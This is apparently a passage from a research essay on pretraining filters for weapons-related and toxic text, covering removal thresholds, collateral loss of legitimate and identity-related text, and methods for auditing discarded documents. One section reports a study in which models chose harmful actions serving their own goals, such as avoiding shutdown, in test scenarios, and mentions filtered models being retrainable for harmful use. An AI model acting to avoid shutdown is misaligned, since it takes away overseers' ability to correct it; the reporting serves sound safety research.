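The strongest reason to treat the two cases differently is that missing a document about weapons may do far more harm than missing an insult. A simple rule shows what follows from this. Let *q* be the probability that a document is hazardous, *H* the harm from keeping a hazardous document, and *B* the value lost by removing a harmless one. Keeping the document has an expected cost of *qH*, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*B*. Removal is the better choice when

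*qH* > (1 − *q*)*B*, which means *q* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

| Harm of a miss compared with a wrong removal | Remove the document if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as great | 9.1% |
| 94 times as great | 1.05% |
| 1,000 times as great | 0.1% |

The third row corresponds to the threshold of 0.0105 in Deep Ignorance, but only if the classifier's scores were calibrated. That would mean, for example, that about 1% of the documents with a score of 0.01 were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues did not show this, and there is a reason to doubt it. About 34% of the classifier's training documents were target text, compared with about 11% of the labelled web pages that the blocklist had flagged. A classifier trained on a mix with more target text tends to overestimate the probability elsewhere. If the mix were the only difference, the correction would be:

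- odds at the threshold: 0.0105 ÷ 0.9895 = 0.0106;
- odds of target text among flagged web pages, divided by the odds in training: 0.129 ÷ 0.517 = 0.25;
- corrected odds: 0.0106 × 0.25 = 0.0026, or a probability of about 0.26%.

The same threshold would then suit someone who considered a miss about 380 times as bad as a wrong removal. The classifier may have needed less correction, because its training set included web pages and it could probably tell them from papers. Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.939. If their classifier's scores were calibrated probabilities, that threshold would mean that removing a harmless document was 15 times as bad as missing one about weapons. Nobody at Anthropic is likely to believe that, so the scores probably weren't calibrated. You therefore can't tell from a threshold alone how a developer weighs the two errors.

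*H* is also easy to overstate. It is the harm an attack would do multiplied by how much one more document in the training data raises the chance of an attack, so it is smaller than the harm itself. If an attack would be a billion times as bad as losing one harmless document, a single document would have to raise the chance of an attack by about one in ten million to make a miss 94 times as bad as a wrong removal. A rare set of working instructions might do that, but a published paper whose contents appear in many other places probably wouldn't. Papers of that kind were the target text in Deep Ignorance.

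Developers also designed toxicity filters to miss less harmful text, even if that meant removing more harmless text. C4's builders removed a page if it contained a single blocked word. Maini and colleagues scored each page with two classifiers and used the higher score, because they wanted to catch as much unsafe text as possible. The higher stakes of weapons-related text may justify accepting even more wrong removals, but developers already accepted many when the stakes were lower.

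#### What the rule leaves out

The rule also applies to a whole filter. If 11.4% of the web documents that the biology blocklist flagged were target text, the blocklist removed 7.8 harmless documents for every target document. Using it would be better than not filtering if a miss were more than 7.8 times as bad as a wrong removal, and many people would accept that it is. But that doesn't justify using the blocklist alone instead of adding a classifier. That choice depends only on the documents that the classifier would have returned to the corpus, and the share of target text among them is presumably lower.

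The rule also treats *B* as fixed, although the value of a document depends on what else the filter removes. Removing one of a thousand papers on hepatitis has little effect on what a model learns, while removing the last ten could eliminate most of what it would have learned about some aspect of the disease. A filter that evaluates each document separately can't account for this, so the developer has to count the removals by subject.

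*B* also includes more than lost information. Stranisci and colleagues asked their annotators to weigh the harm of keeping each sentence against the harm of removing it, rather than judge whether it was toxic. From the answers, the researchers identified seven kinds of harm from keeping text and seven from removing it, including harm to how groups are represented. An equivalent test of a hazard filter would need biologists, because most readers can't judge whether a technical paper would help someone make a weapon.

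High stakes can justify accepting more false positives, but a developer still needs to estimate how many there are and what subjects they cover. Without that estimate, the developer can't tell whether the filter makes the intended tradeoff.

### Repairing the loss

A filtered model can still use facts supplied in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a closed model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. The database could also hold papers that the filter removed by mistake.

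This would not fully make up for a collateral loss, because someone has to know which papers are missing before adding them. The team also designed each question in its test of this ability to be easy for a non-expert who had read a paper's abstract, so the test measured whether the model could find a fact in a passage. An immunologist may need a model that can draw on hundreds of papers and notice that a result conflicts with them.

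Poor understanding of a dialect is harder to fix with a prompt because it affects every sentence the user writes. It may also seem a different kind of harm. Dodge and colleagues distinguish allocational harm, which denies a group some benefit, from representational harm, which concerns how a group is portrayed. Their example of representational harm came from text that C4 had kept. In paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of the words expressing a sentiment were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab".

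Dodge and colleagues class the removal of minority text as an allocational harm, because translation or search may work worse for the people it concerns. A virologist whose model has lost part of the literature would suffer the same kind of harm. But C4's losses fell on groups that already faced discrimination, and Dodge and colleagues argue that the exclusion made existing inequality and stigma worse.

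Removal could also cause representational harm. If a filter drops articles about same-sex marriage but keeps hostile ones that avoid the listed words, the remaining text portrays gay people more negatively. Dodge and colleagues did not compare how C4 portrayed gay people before and after filtering, so the size of this effect is unknown. A hazard filter seems less likely to misrepresent virologists, although it might misrepresent people with the diseases that virologists study.

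Scientists probably also have more influence over developers than the groups that C4's filter affected. They have universities and professional societies to speak for them, and AI companies want them as customers. The Anthropic employee who explained why the company had not adopted a broad filter said one reason was that it would disadvantage scientists. But many people who need medical knowledge are students, nurses or patients, who have much less influence.

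Influence also helps only if people know they have lost something. The C4 audit had an author affiliated with Queer in AI, an organisation of LGBTQ people in the field, so at least one affected group was represented among the researchers. Biologists have more institutional support, but they can't read what OpenAI's filters discarded.

### Knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues propose another difference, in the benefits of filtering. Their filter made models durably ignorant of the target material, yet other researchers had found that models trained on some harmful text could end up safer than models trained without it. They suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents. They expect it to work less well against propensities, such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests, because these don't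 depend on precise facts.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how toxic training text affects later attempts to control a model in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, which made up as much as 25% of the training data. The models produced more toxic text as the 4chan share rose. Li, Chen and colleagues then used inference-time intervention, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity associated with toxicity and shifts the activity away from it while the model writes. With this intervention, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text produced less toxic output than models trained on C4 alone, but the benefit shrank when the share rose further.

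The proposed explanation is that a model trained on few examples of toxicity represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity also disrupts other abilities. More examples make the representation more distinct. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxicity better when they read the internal activity of the model trained with 25% 4chan text.

The experiment has two limitations as evidence about filters. Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 text constant, so models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. The blocklist had also already removed identity content and medical text, along with pornography, from C4, their "clean" corpus, so adding 4chan posts doesn't show what would happen if a developer put that text back.

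Maini and colleagues found that the model trained only on the safest web pages complied with more harmful requests, but only after further training on mathematics problems. Immediately after safety training, all their main models complied with almost none. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own tests on versions of one of the filtered models and found that it was not consistently harder to retrain for harmful use than unfiltered ones, and that it was vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of the unwanted behaviour.

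Part of the contrast may come from what the researchers measured. The biology experiment tested whether a model knew the answer, while the tests of harmful requests checked whether it tried to comply. A model that willingly gave a wrong answer about weapons would look safe in the first kind of test and unsafe in the second. A single experiment that filtered out both kinds of text and gave every model both kinds of test would allow a better comparison.

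#### Evidence that complicates the distinction

Tice, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering can change how a model tends to behave. They removed most discussion of AI, including stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000, and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the remaining text. They then tested it with scenarios in which an AI had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one that would serve its own goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

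| Training text | Harmful choices, main questions | Harmful choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The filter reduced harmful choices, although adding good examples worked much better. The unfiltered model chose the harmful option 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The study shows that removing text can influence which action a model chooses, but it does not show that the effect would survive an attempt to reverse it, which is what O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is about.

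A later result from the same study fits the findings on toxic text better. After further training for helpfulness and safety, a model that had seen extra documents about misbehaving AI made fewer harmful choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad examples early in training may make the behaviour easier to correct later.

Hazard filters may also avoid a side effect of toxicity filters, which made models worse at recognising toxic text. A developer may want a model to recognise questions about weapons so that it can refuse them, even if it couldn't answer them well. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models trained without medical text were only slightly worse at recognising it than models trained on unfiltered data, and the gap closed as the models grew. But medicine is a common subject with a distinctive vocabulary, so the result may not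 hold for narrower subjects.

If O'Brien and colleagues are right, hazard filters improve safety more, relative to the amount of text they remove, than toxicity filters did. But their hypothesis also gives a reason to expect a greater loss of legitimate knowledge. If a model learns precise hazardous facts from a few documents, it presumably learns precise legitimate facts the same way. A filter that wrongly removed the few good papers on a rare disease could leave the model with as little knowledge of that disease as of the hazard the filter was meant to target.

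### Disease text about peoples and places

Identity content and scientific text, which the comparison has so far treated as separate, overlap in writing about disease, because that writing is often also about particular groups of people. The history of HIV includes much of the recent history of gay men in the United States, and accounts of Ebola often describe life in West or Central Africa. A biology filter may therefore remove identity content as well as science, though the evidence for this hypothesis is thin.

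In one of the twelve examples published in Deep Ignorance, the filter removed an exercise in summarising a news article about deadly viruses, which mentions the Ebola outbreak then "devastating West Africa". The article is mainly about viruses, so the example shows only that the filter can remove popular writing about an epidemic in a named region.

The published sample of the blocklist includes "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola; "elvitegravir", an HIV drug; and "microcephaly", a condition in newborns that became closely associated with Brazil during the Zika epidemic. Because a document needed two listed terms to be flagged, a memoir about living with HIV would often pass the filter, while a report from a clinic in Botswana might not. But the filter also removed many non-technical documents about COVID, so it affected more than scientific papers.

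O'Brien and colleagues also mention "discussions of deceased individuals" among the Wikipedia articles that the filter probably removed correctly. This may be a slip for "diseases". If they meant it literally, the filter was removing biographies, and it is important to know whose.

Blocklists can affect a region for reasons their makers did not anticipate. Stranisci and colleagues examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among those mentioning Central Americans, the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3%, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. Nearly all of these sentences therefore contained a word on a list made for sexual and obscene language. The list would not necessarily remove nearly everything about Central America, because the percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged.

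Places with little text online would be most exposed. Dodge and colleagues estimated that C4 contained only 0.03% as many pages hosted in Nigeria as in the United States, though many Nigerian websites use servers abroad. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents about one country, a fifth of them about an epidemic, and 10 million about another, 0.5% of them about the same epidemic. A filter that removed half of the epidemic documents would remove 10% of all documents about the first country and 0.25% of those about the second.

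If much of the text about a country concerns disease, removing some of it could weaken a model's association between that country and disease, but it could also remove the work of local doctors, patients' own accounts and the history of campaigns for treatment. A developer that used both kinds of filter, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, could lose text about HIV to either one, since the subject involves both sex and virology.

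Someone with the discard set could test the hypothesis by comparing how often the filter removed documents about Sierra Leone and documents about Denmark. Similar rates would be evidence against it.

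## How to audit what a hazard filter discards

To compare removal rates for Sierra Leone and Denmark, an auditor needs the documents the filter removed, or at least a detailed record of them. Outsiders could audit C4's blocklist because researchers had posted versions of the corpus with and without the blocklist applied. For most newer corpora, only the developer can preserve that evidence, and the disclosure laws described earlier require only a description of the filtering.

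The discard set takes little space to store. The pretraining corpus in Deep Ignorance averaged about 1,200 tokens per document. At four bytes per token, the 34.5 million documents that the blocklist removed would take up about 170 gigabytes, or about 500 if they were three times as long as average, and either amount would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

For each removed document, the developer should also store the terms that matched, the classifier's score and the version of the filter. The developer can then work out which documents would return to the corpus if it dropped a term or raised the threshold, without running the filter again. The record should also include the results of the quality and duplicate filters, because removing a page as hazardous doesn't change the final corpus if a quality filter would have dropped it anyway.

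### Labelling a random sample

The share of target text in a random sample of discards is an estimate of the filter's precision. If experts label *n* documents and find that a share *p* of them are target text, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Labelling 400 documents gives a margin of error of at most 4.9 percentage points, or 3.1 points if precision is near the 11% estimated for the Deep Ignorance blocklist. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the discard set. O'Brien and colleagues thought that labelling their real corpus would be too much work, but a sample of 400 documents would have given them a useful estimate.

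The labellers need the developer's definition of target text, or they will judge the filter by a different standard from the one it was meant to apply. O'Brien and colleagues published the instructions they gave Llama but redacted the definition, so an outside virologist can't say for certain which of the twelve published examples the filter was right to remove.

It also helps to count discarded text that is unrelated to the hazard separately from legitimate text on a related subject. Fixing the first kind of error takes a better classifier, while fixing the second may take a narrower definition of a hazard. In computer security, the auditor could report precision under both a narrow and a broad definition of a hazard.

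When precision is low, a few labelling mistakes can distort the estimate. If experts labelled 5% of the harmless documents as hazardous and made no other mistakes, a true precision of 11% would look like 15%. Labellers may also assume that any document the filter removed is dangerous. Mixing in documents that the filter kept, without telling labellers which ones they are, would make it harder for them to rely on that assumption.

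### Sampling small subjects separately

If documents on tropical diseases make up 0.5% of the discard set, a random sample of 400 will contain two on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. The table shows how many random discards the auditor would have to review to find enough of them.

| Documents on the subject | Largest margin of error for the subject | Random discards needed |
|---|---|---|
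| 25 | ±20 points | 5,000 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 20,000 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 80,000 |

It is much easier to find all the discarded documents on tropical diseases with a lightweight subject classifier and sample them separately. The auditor can do the same for each source and language. For the Deep Ignorance filter, question-and-answer sites and non-English text would be obvious choices because its makers had already noticed likely mistakes there.

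Extra documents sampled from one subject need to be weighted by that subject's share of the discard set when estimating overall precision. For example, if experts find that 44 of 400 random discards are target text, along with 60 of 100 extra discards from a subject that makes up 0.5% of the discard set, pooling all 500 gives a precision of 21%. Weighting each group by its true share gives about 11%.

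As with African American English in C4, the discard set alone doesn't show how much of a subject the filter removed. The auditor also has to count how many documents on each subject stayed in the corpus.

Suppose a filter discarded 50,000 documents on tropical diseases, and experts judge 80 of a sample of 100 to be legitimate. The filter then removed about 40,000 legitimate documents. If another 60,000 legitimate documents stayed in the corpus, it removed 40% of the legitimate text, with a sampling error of about two points either way. Errors by the subject classifier would add to this uncertainty. The auditor should repeat the calculation in tokens to allow for the filter's bias against long documents.

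### Looking for the largest mistakes first

Reading random documents is an inefficient way to find mistakes that come from a few bad rules. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes a more direct approach, used in building a web corpus to train the Falcon models. The team filtered adult material by web address because earlier research had shown that filters based on a page's words or content removed too much medical, legal and minority text. They started with a public blocklist of 4.6 million websites, originally meant for universities.

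Penedo and colleagues ran the list over 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million of them (0.73%). The number of matches per site ranged from one to 79,000. They inspected by hand every site with more than 4,000 matches, which was at most about 1,500 sites (6.04 million divided by 4,000). They found blogging platforms and news sites about popular culture among these and took them off the list. Fewer than 100 sites had been listed by mistake, but they write that these accounted for a significant portion of the removed pages, though they don't give the percentage.

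This inspection took little work and corrected large errors before anyone trained a model on the corpus, but it would have missed many small ones. A 300-page website for a gay teenagers' support group would not have reached the cutoff, even if the list had blocked every such site on the web.

A developer could inspect a hazard filter in the same way, ranking websites and journals by how many documents the filter removed from each. The developer could also rank the blocklist's terms by how many documents deleting each term alone would restore. The Deep Ignorance blocklist had 6,178 terms, and a biologist could check the few hundred with the largest effect in a day or two. The biologist would probably remove a term like "hematopoiesis".

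#### Clustering the rest

Both methods can miss a subject that nobody thought to look for if its documents come from many small sites. Clustering can help, as it did when Dodge and colleagues found discarded pages on infant care. They clustered only discarded documents, which shows what subjects the discards cover but not what share of each subject the filter removed. Clustering discarded and retained documents together would also show each cluster's removal rate. The auditor could then read 20 documents from each of the clusters with the highest rates.

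### OpenAI's correction for DALL·E 2

In 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described a filter's side effects in unusual detail. DALL·E 2 generates images from written descriptions, and OpenAI trained it on hundreds of millions of captioned images after using classifiers to remove violent and sexual ones. OpenAI chose to accept many wrong removals because it is much easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed images did not violate its policy.

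To test the filters, the company trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. When asked for pictures of "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering, which took only a few minutes. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and "man" by 6%. These figures don't measure the share of images that show women, because captions don't always mention a person's sex. They also don't show how many removals were mistakes. OpenAI suggests that the classifiers may have been biased, but also that the original dataset may have shown women in more sexualised contexts. In that case, even an accurate filter would have removed more images of women than of men.

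#### How the reweighting works

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more influence during training. It drew equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each had come from. The weight of an image was then

weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

Because the two samples are the same size, this ratio estimates how much more common such images were before filtering than after. OpenAI illustrates this with a dataset split evenly between cats and dogs, from which a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. The formula gives the last two columns below.

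| | Share before filtering | Share after filtering | Probability of "unfiltered" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 50% | 33.3% | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Cats | 50% | 66.7% | 0.43 | 0.75 |

Multiplying each post-filter share by its weight brings both back to 50%. Each remaining dog counts twice as much as each remaining cat, and the classifier did not need cats and dogs specified as the relevant categories.

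The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. Every image that survived the filter is in both datasets, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give them all the same weight (0.95 if the filter had removed 5%). OpenAI used a simple classifier on top of a small image-recognition model, so that its predictions would reflect broad categories but remain uncertain for individual images.

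After reweighting, the frequency of one word was 1% above its original value and the other was 1% below. The post lists the words in a different order from before, so it is slightly unclear which is which. Either way, the frequency of "woman" relative to "man", which filtering had lowered by 8.5%, returned to within about 2% of its original value. The problem may not have gone away entirely, since OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, in a passage on imagery of women, mentions biases that a later filtering classifier may have learned.

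#### Reweighting after a hazard filter

Reweighting can restore a subject's share of the training data, but not the facts that were removed. If a filter removes half of the papers on a rare disease, counting the others twice won't teach a model what the missing papers contained. Reweighting therefore works better for problems of balance, such as how often a model depicts women, than for loss of specialist knowledge.

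Reweighting the retained documents could also weaken a hazard filter. The documents that most resemble the discarded ones get the highest weights, and any target text that the filter missed is likely to be among them. The replacement method in Deep Ignorance partly avoids this problem because a classifier had cleared the replacement documents.

Even without using the weights in training, a developer could calculate them and read the highest-weighted documents to see which kinds of text the filter had partly removed.

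### Training paired models

The developer has to train models with and without the filter, as OpenAI did with GLIDE, to find out whether the removals reduced a model's knowledge. The auditor can use the labelled samples to choose which subjects to test. If the filter removed 40% of the legitimate text on tropical diseases and 1% of the legitimate text on botany, the tests should concentrate on tropical diseases.

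A third model, trained on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random, would make the results easier to interpret. If it did as badly as the filtered model, the cause would be the amount of text removed rather than its subject.

The test also has to be long enough. Both models answer the same questions, so only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If a share *d* of the questions are of this kind, the smallest significant difference between the models is about

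1.96 × √(*d* ÷ *n*)

If *d* is 20%, a 500-question test can detect a difference of 3.9 points, and a 2,000-question test can detect a difference of 2 points. The formula doesn't account for chance differences between training runs, which seemed to be about a point on MMLU in Deep Ignorance. Measuring those would require training each model more than once.

This is the most expensive part of an audit, but a developer that filters the annealing text separately can reduce the expense by comparing two annealing runs started from the same partly trained model. With the split used in Deep Ignorance, each run would take about an eleventh of the compute needed for full pretraining. The comparison would not measure the effect of removing text earlier in training.

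Another useful experiment is to return the documents that experts judged legitimate and retrain the model. If its score on the hazardous questions stays low, removing those documents was unnecessary. If the score rises, some of the protection came from removing legitimate science, and the developer has to decide whether that protection justifies leaving that science out. A proper test would return many more documents than experts can read, so a classifier trained on the experts' labels would have to choose the rest.

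### Secrecy and cost

One objection to an audit is that the discard set could help an attacker, which is why O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs. Their pretraining documents came from DCLM, a public web corpus, so the secret was which documents the filter had picked out. By the earlier estimate, the blocklist raised the share of target text from about 1% to 11%, and the classifier's scores would have let an attacker start with the most suspicious documents.

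The discard set could help an attacker, which is a good reason not to publish all of it, and this reason gets stronger as the filter gets more precise. But an audit is most useful when the filter is imprecise, which is also when the discard set is least useful to an attacker. In either case, experts can label a sample without publishing it. The developer could even release the documents the experts judged harmless, which other developers could use to test their own filters.

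Having experts label the discards might cost about $70,000. This assumes an audit of 400 random discards plus 100 from each of ten subjects, with two biologists each spending ten minutes on every document. They would work about 470 hours in total, at an assumed rate of $150 an hour. The audit could cost less if other staff first set aside documents that need no expert, such as reports on oil prices. A company training large commercial models could easily afford the audit, but many academic groups could not.

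Developers can also object that their filters are trade secrets. A blocklist or classifier may well be one, and competitors would learn something about the corpus from a count of documents by subject. They would learn less from removal rates, because a rate of 20% for immunology papers could mean that the filter removed 2,000 of 10,000 papers or 200,000 of a million.

Broad statistics would do little to help anyone evade a filter, but very detailed ones are riskier. If a table showed that a filter had removed 95% of the text on one narrow laboratory technique, readers would learn that the developer considered the technique dangerous. Developers can avoid this by reporting on broad subjects and merging small categories, much as statistical offices do to protect individuals.

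### Who should do the looking

There are several ways to let outsiders learn about a discard set without publishing it.

| Arrangement | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | Removal rates and estimated precision by subject | Outsiders have to trust the developer's labels and categories |
| Vetted access | Researchers can ask their own questions | Someone has to vet them and run a secure system |
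| Auditors under confidentiality | An independent judgement based on the documents | The public sees only a summary |

Aggregate statistics are a reasonable place to start because they are the easiest to publish and carry the least risk. On their own, they would probably leave out whatever the developer didn't think to count. Stranisci and Hardmeier could examine gender and origin, and Dodge and colleagues could examine dialect, because both teams had the text and could choose their own categories.

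An auditor can check the statistics if the developer doesn't choose which documents are sampled. The developer could first commit to a list of discards, for example by giving the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and the auditor could then draw a random sample from the list. This would prevent the developer from later swapping out embarrassing documents without detection, but not from leaving them off the original list.

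#### Proposals for tiered access to biological data

Researchers have recently proposed controls on hazardous biological data, but these mainly apply before pretraining filters do. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The higher levels cover data on viruses that could help an AI model learn dangerous properties, with stricter controls at each level.

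Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the framework, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers need it because they have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky. As a result, she says, some "make their best guess" and leave out viral data. Text filters have the same problem, since each developer writes its own definition of a hazard.

The framework would not solve that problem. It covers newly created data, such as genetic sequences and laboratory measurements, before they reach AI developers, and it includes no audit of what developers remove from text corpora. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) is less relevant because it deals with who may use finished tools.

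Some of the methods would transfer well, however. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, where approved researchers send their code to the data and take away only checked results. OpenSAFELY already does this with English health records. A researcher could use such a system to count discarded documents about each country, or to run a dialect classifier over them, without downloading any. Bloomfield and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that these environments work for large-scale AI training, but counting documents needs far less computing power.

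The framework would also give scientists a guaranteed timetable for decisions and a right to appeal to a neutral body. Bloomfield and colleagues want this partly because researchers have waited months for access to human genetic data held by the US National Institutes of Health, and have found refusals difficult or impossible to challenge. A pretraining filter gives authors even less recourse, because they don't know it has removed their work. A developer could let a journal look up its own removal rate and ask for a review, while limiting searches so that nobody could reconstruct the discard set.

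They also recommend lifting the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, so that scientists can share it quickly. This would be hard to apply to pretraining, because a developer can't lift the filter for a model it has already trained, and the outbreak may be over by the time it trains the next one. It could, however, give the model access to discarded papers on the disease through a search tool.

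#### Proposals for outside audits

According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, outside auditors of AI companies typically work through the same public interfaces as customers and are rarely allowed to examine training data or its documentation.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for much deeper access, which would let auditors interview staff and see confidential material, including a model's internals, training processes, records of computing use and governance documents. A discard set could count as part of the training process, but this list doesn't mention it. The proposal also concentrates on safety and security, so auditors following it might check whether a filter had removed enough without checking whether it had removed too much. It does, however, include harm from unreliable models among the risks to examine.

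Its practical arrangements would suit a discard set. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, under agreements with penalties for leaks, and publish a redacted report. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms. They also want auditors to choose their own measures, and to draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason.

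Independence is harder to secure, because a company that pays its auditor can usually replace it. The proposal calls for urgent research into other ways of funding audits. Expertise is also scarce. An audit of a biology filter needs people who can recognise hazardous text, and others who would notice that half the literature on a parasite was missing.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's conclusions expire when the conditions they depend on change. For a hazard filter, those conditions include the corpus, so a developer that reuses a filter on new text, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, would need a new audit.
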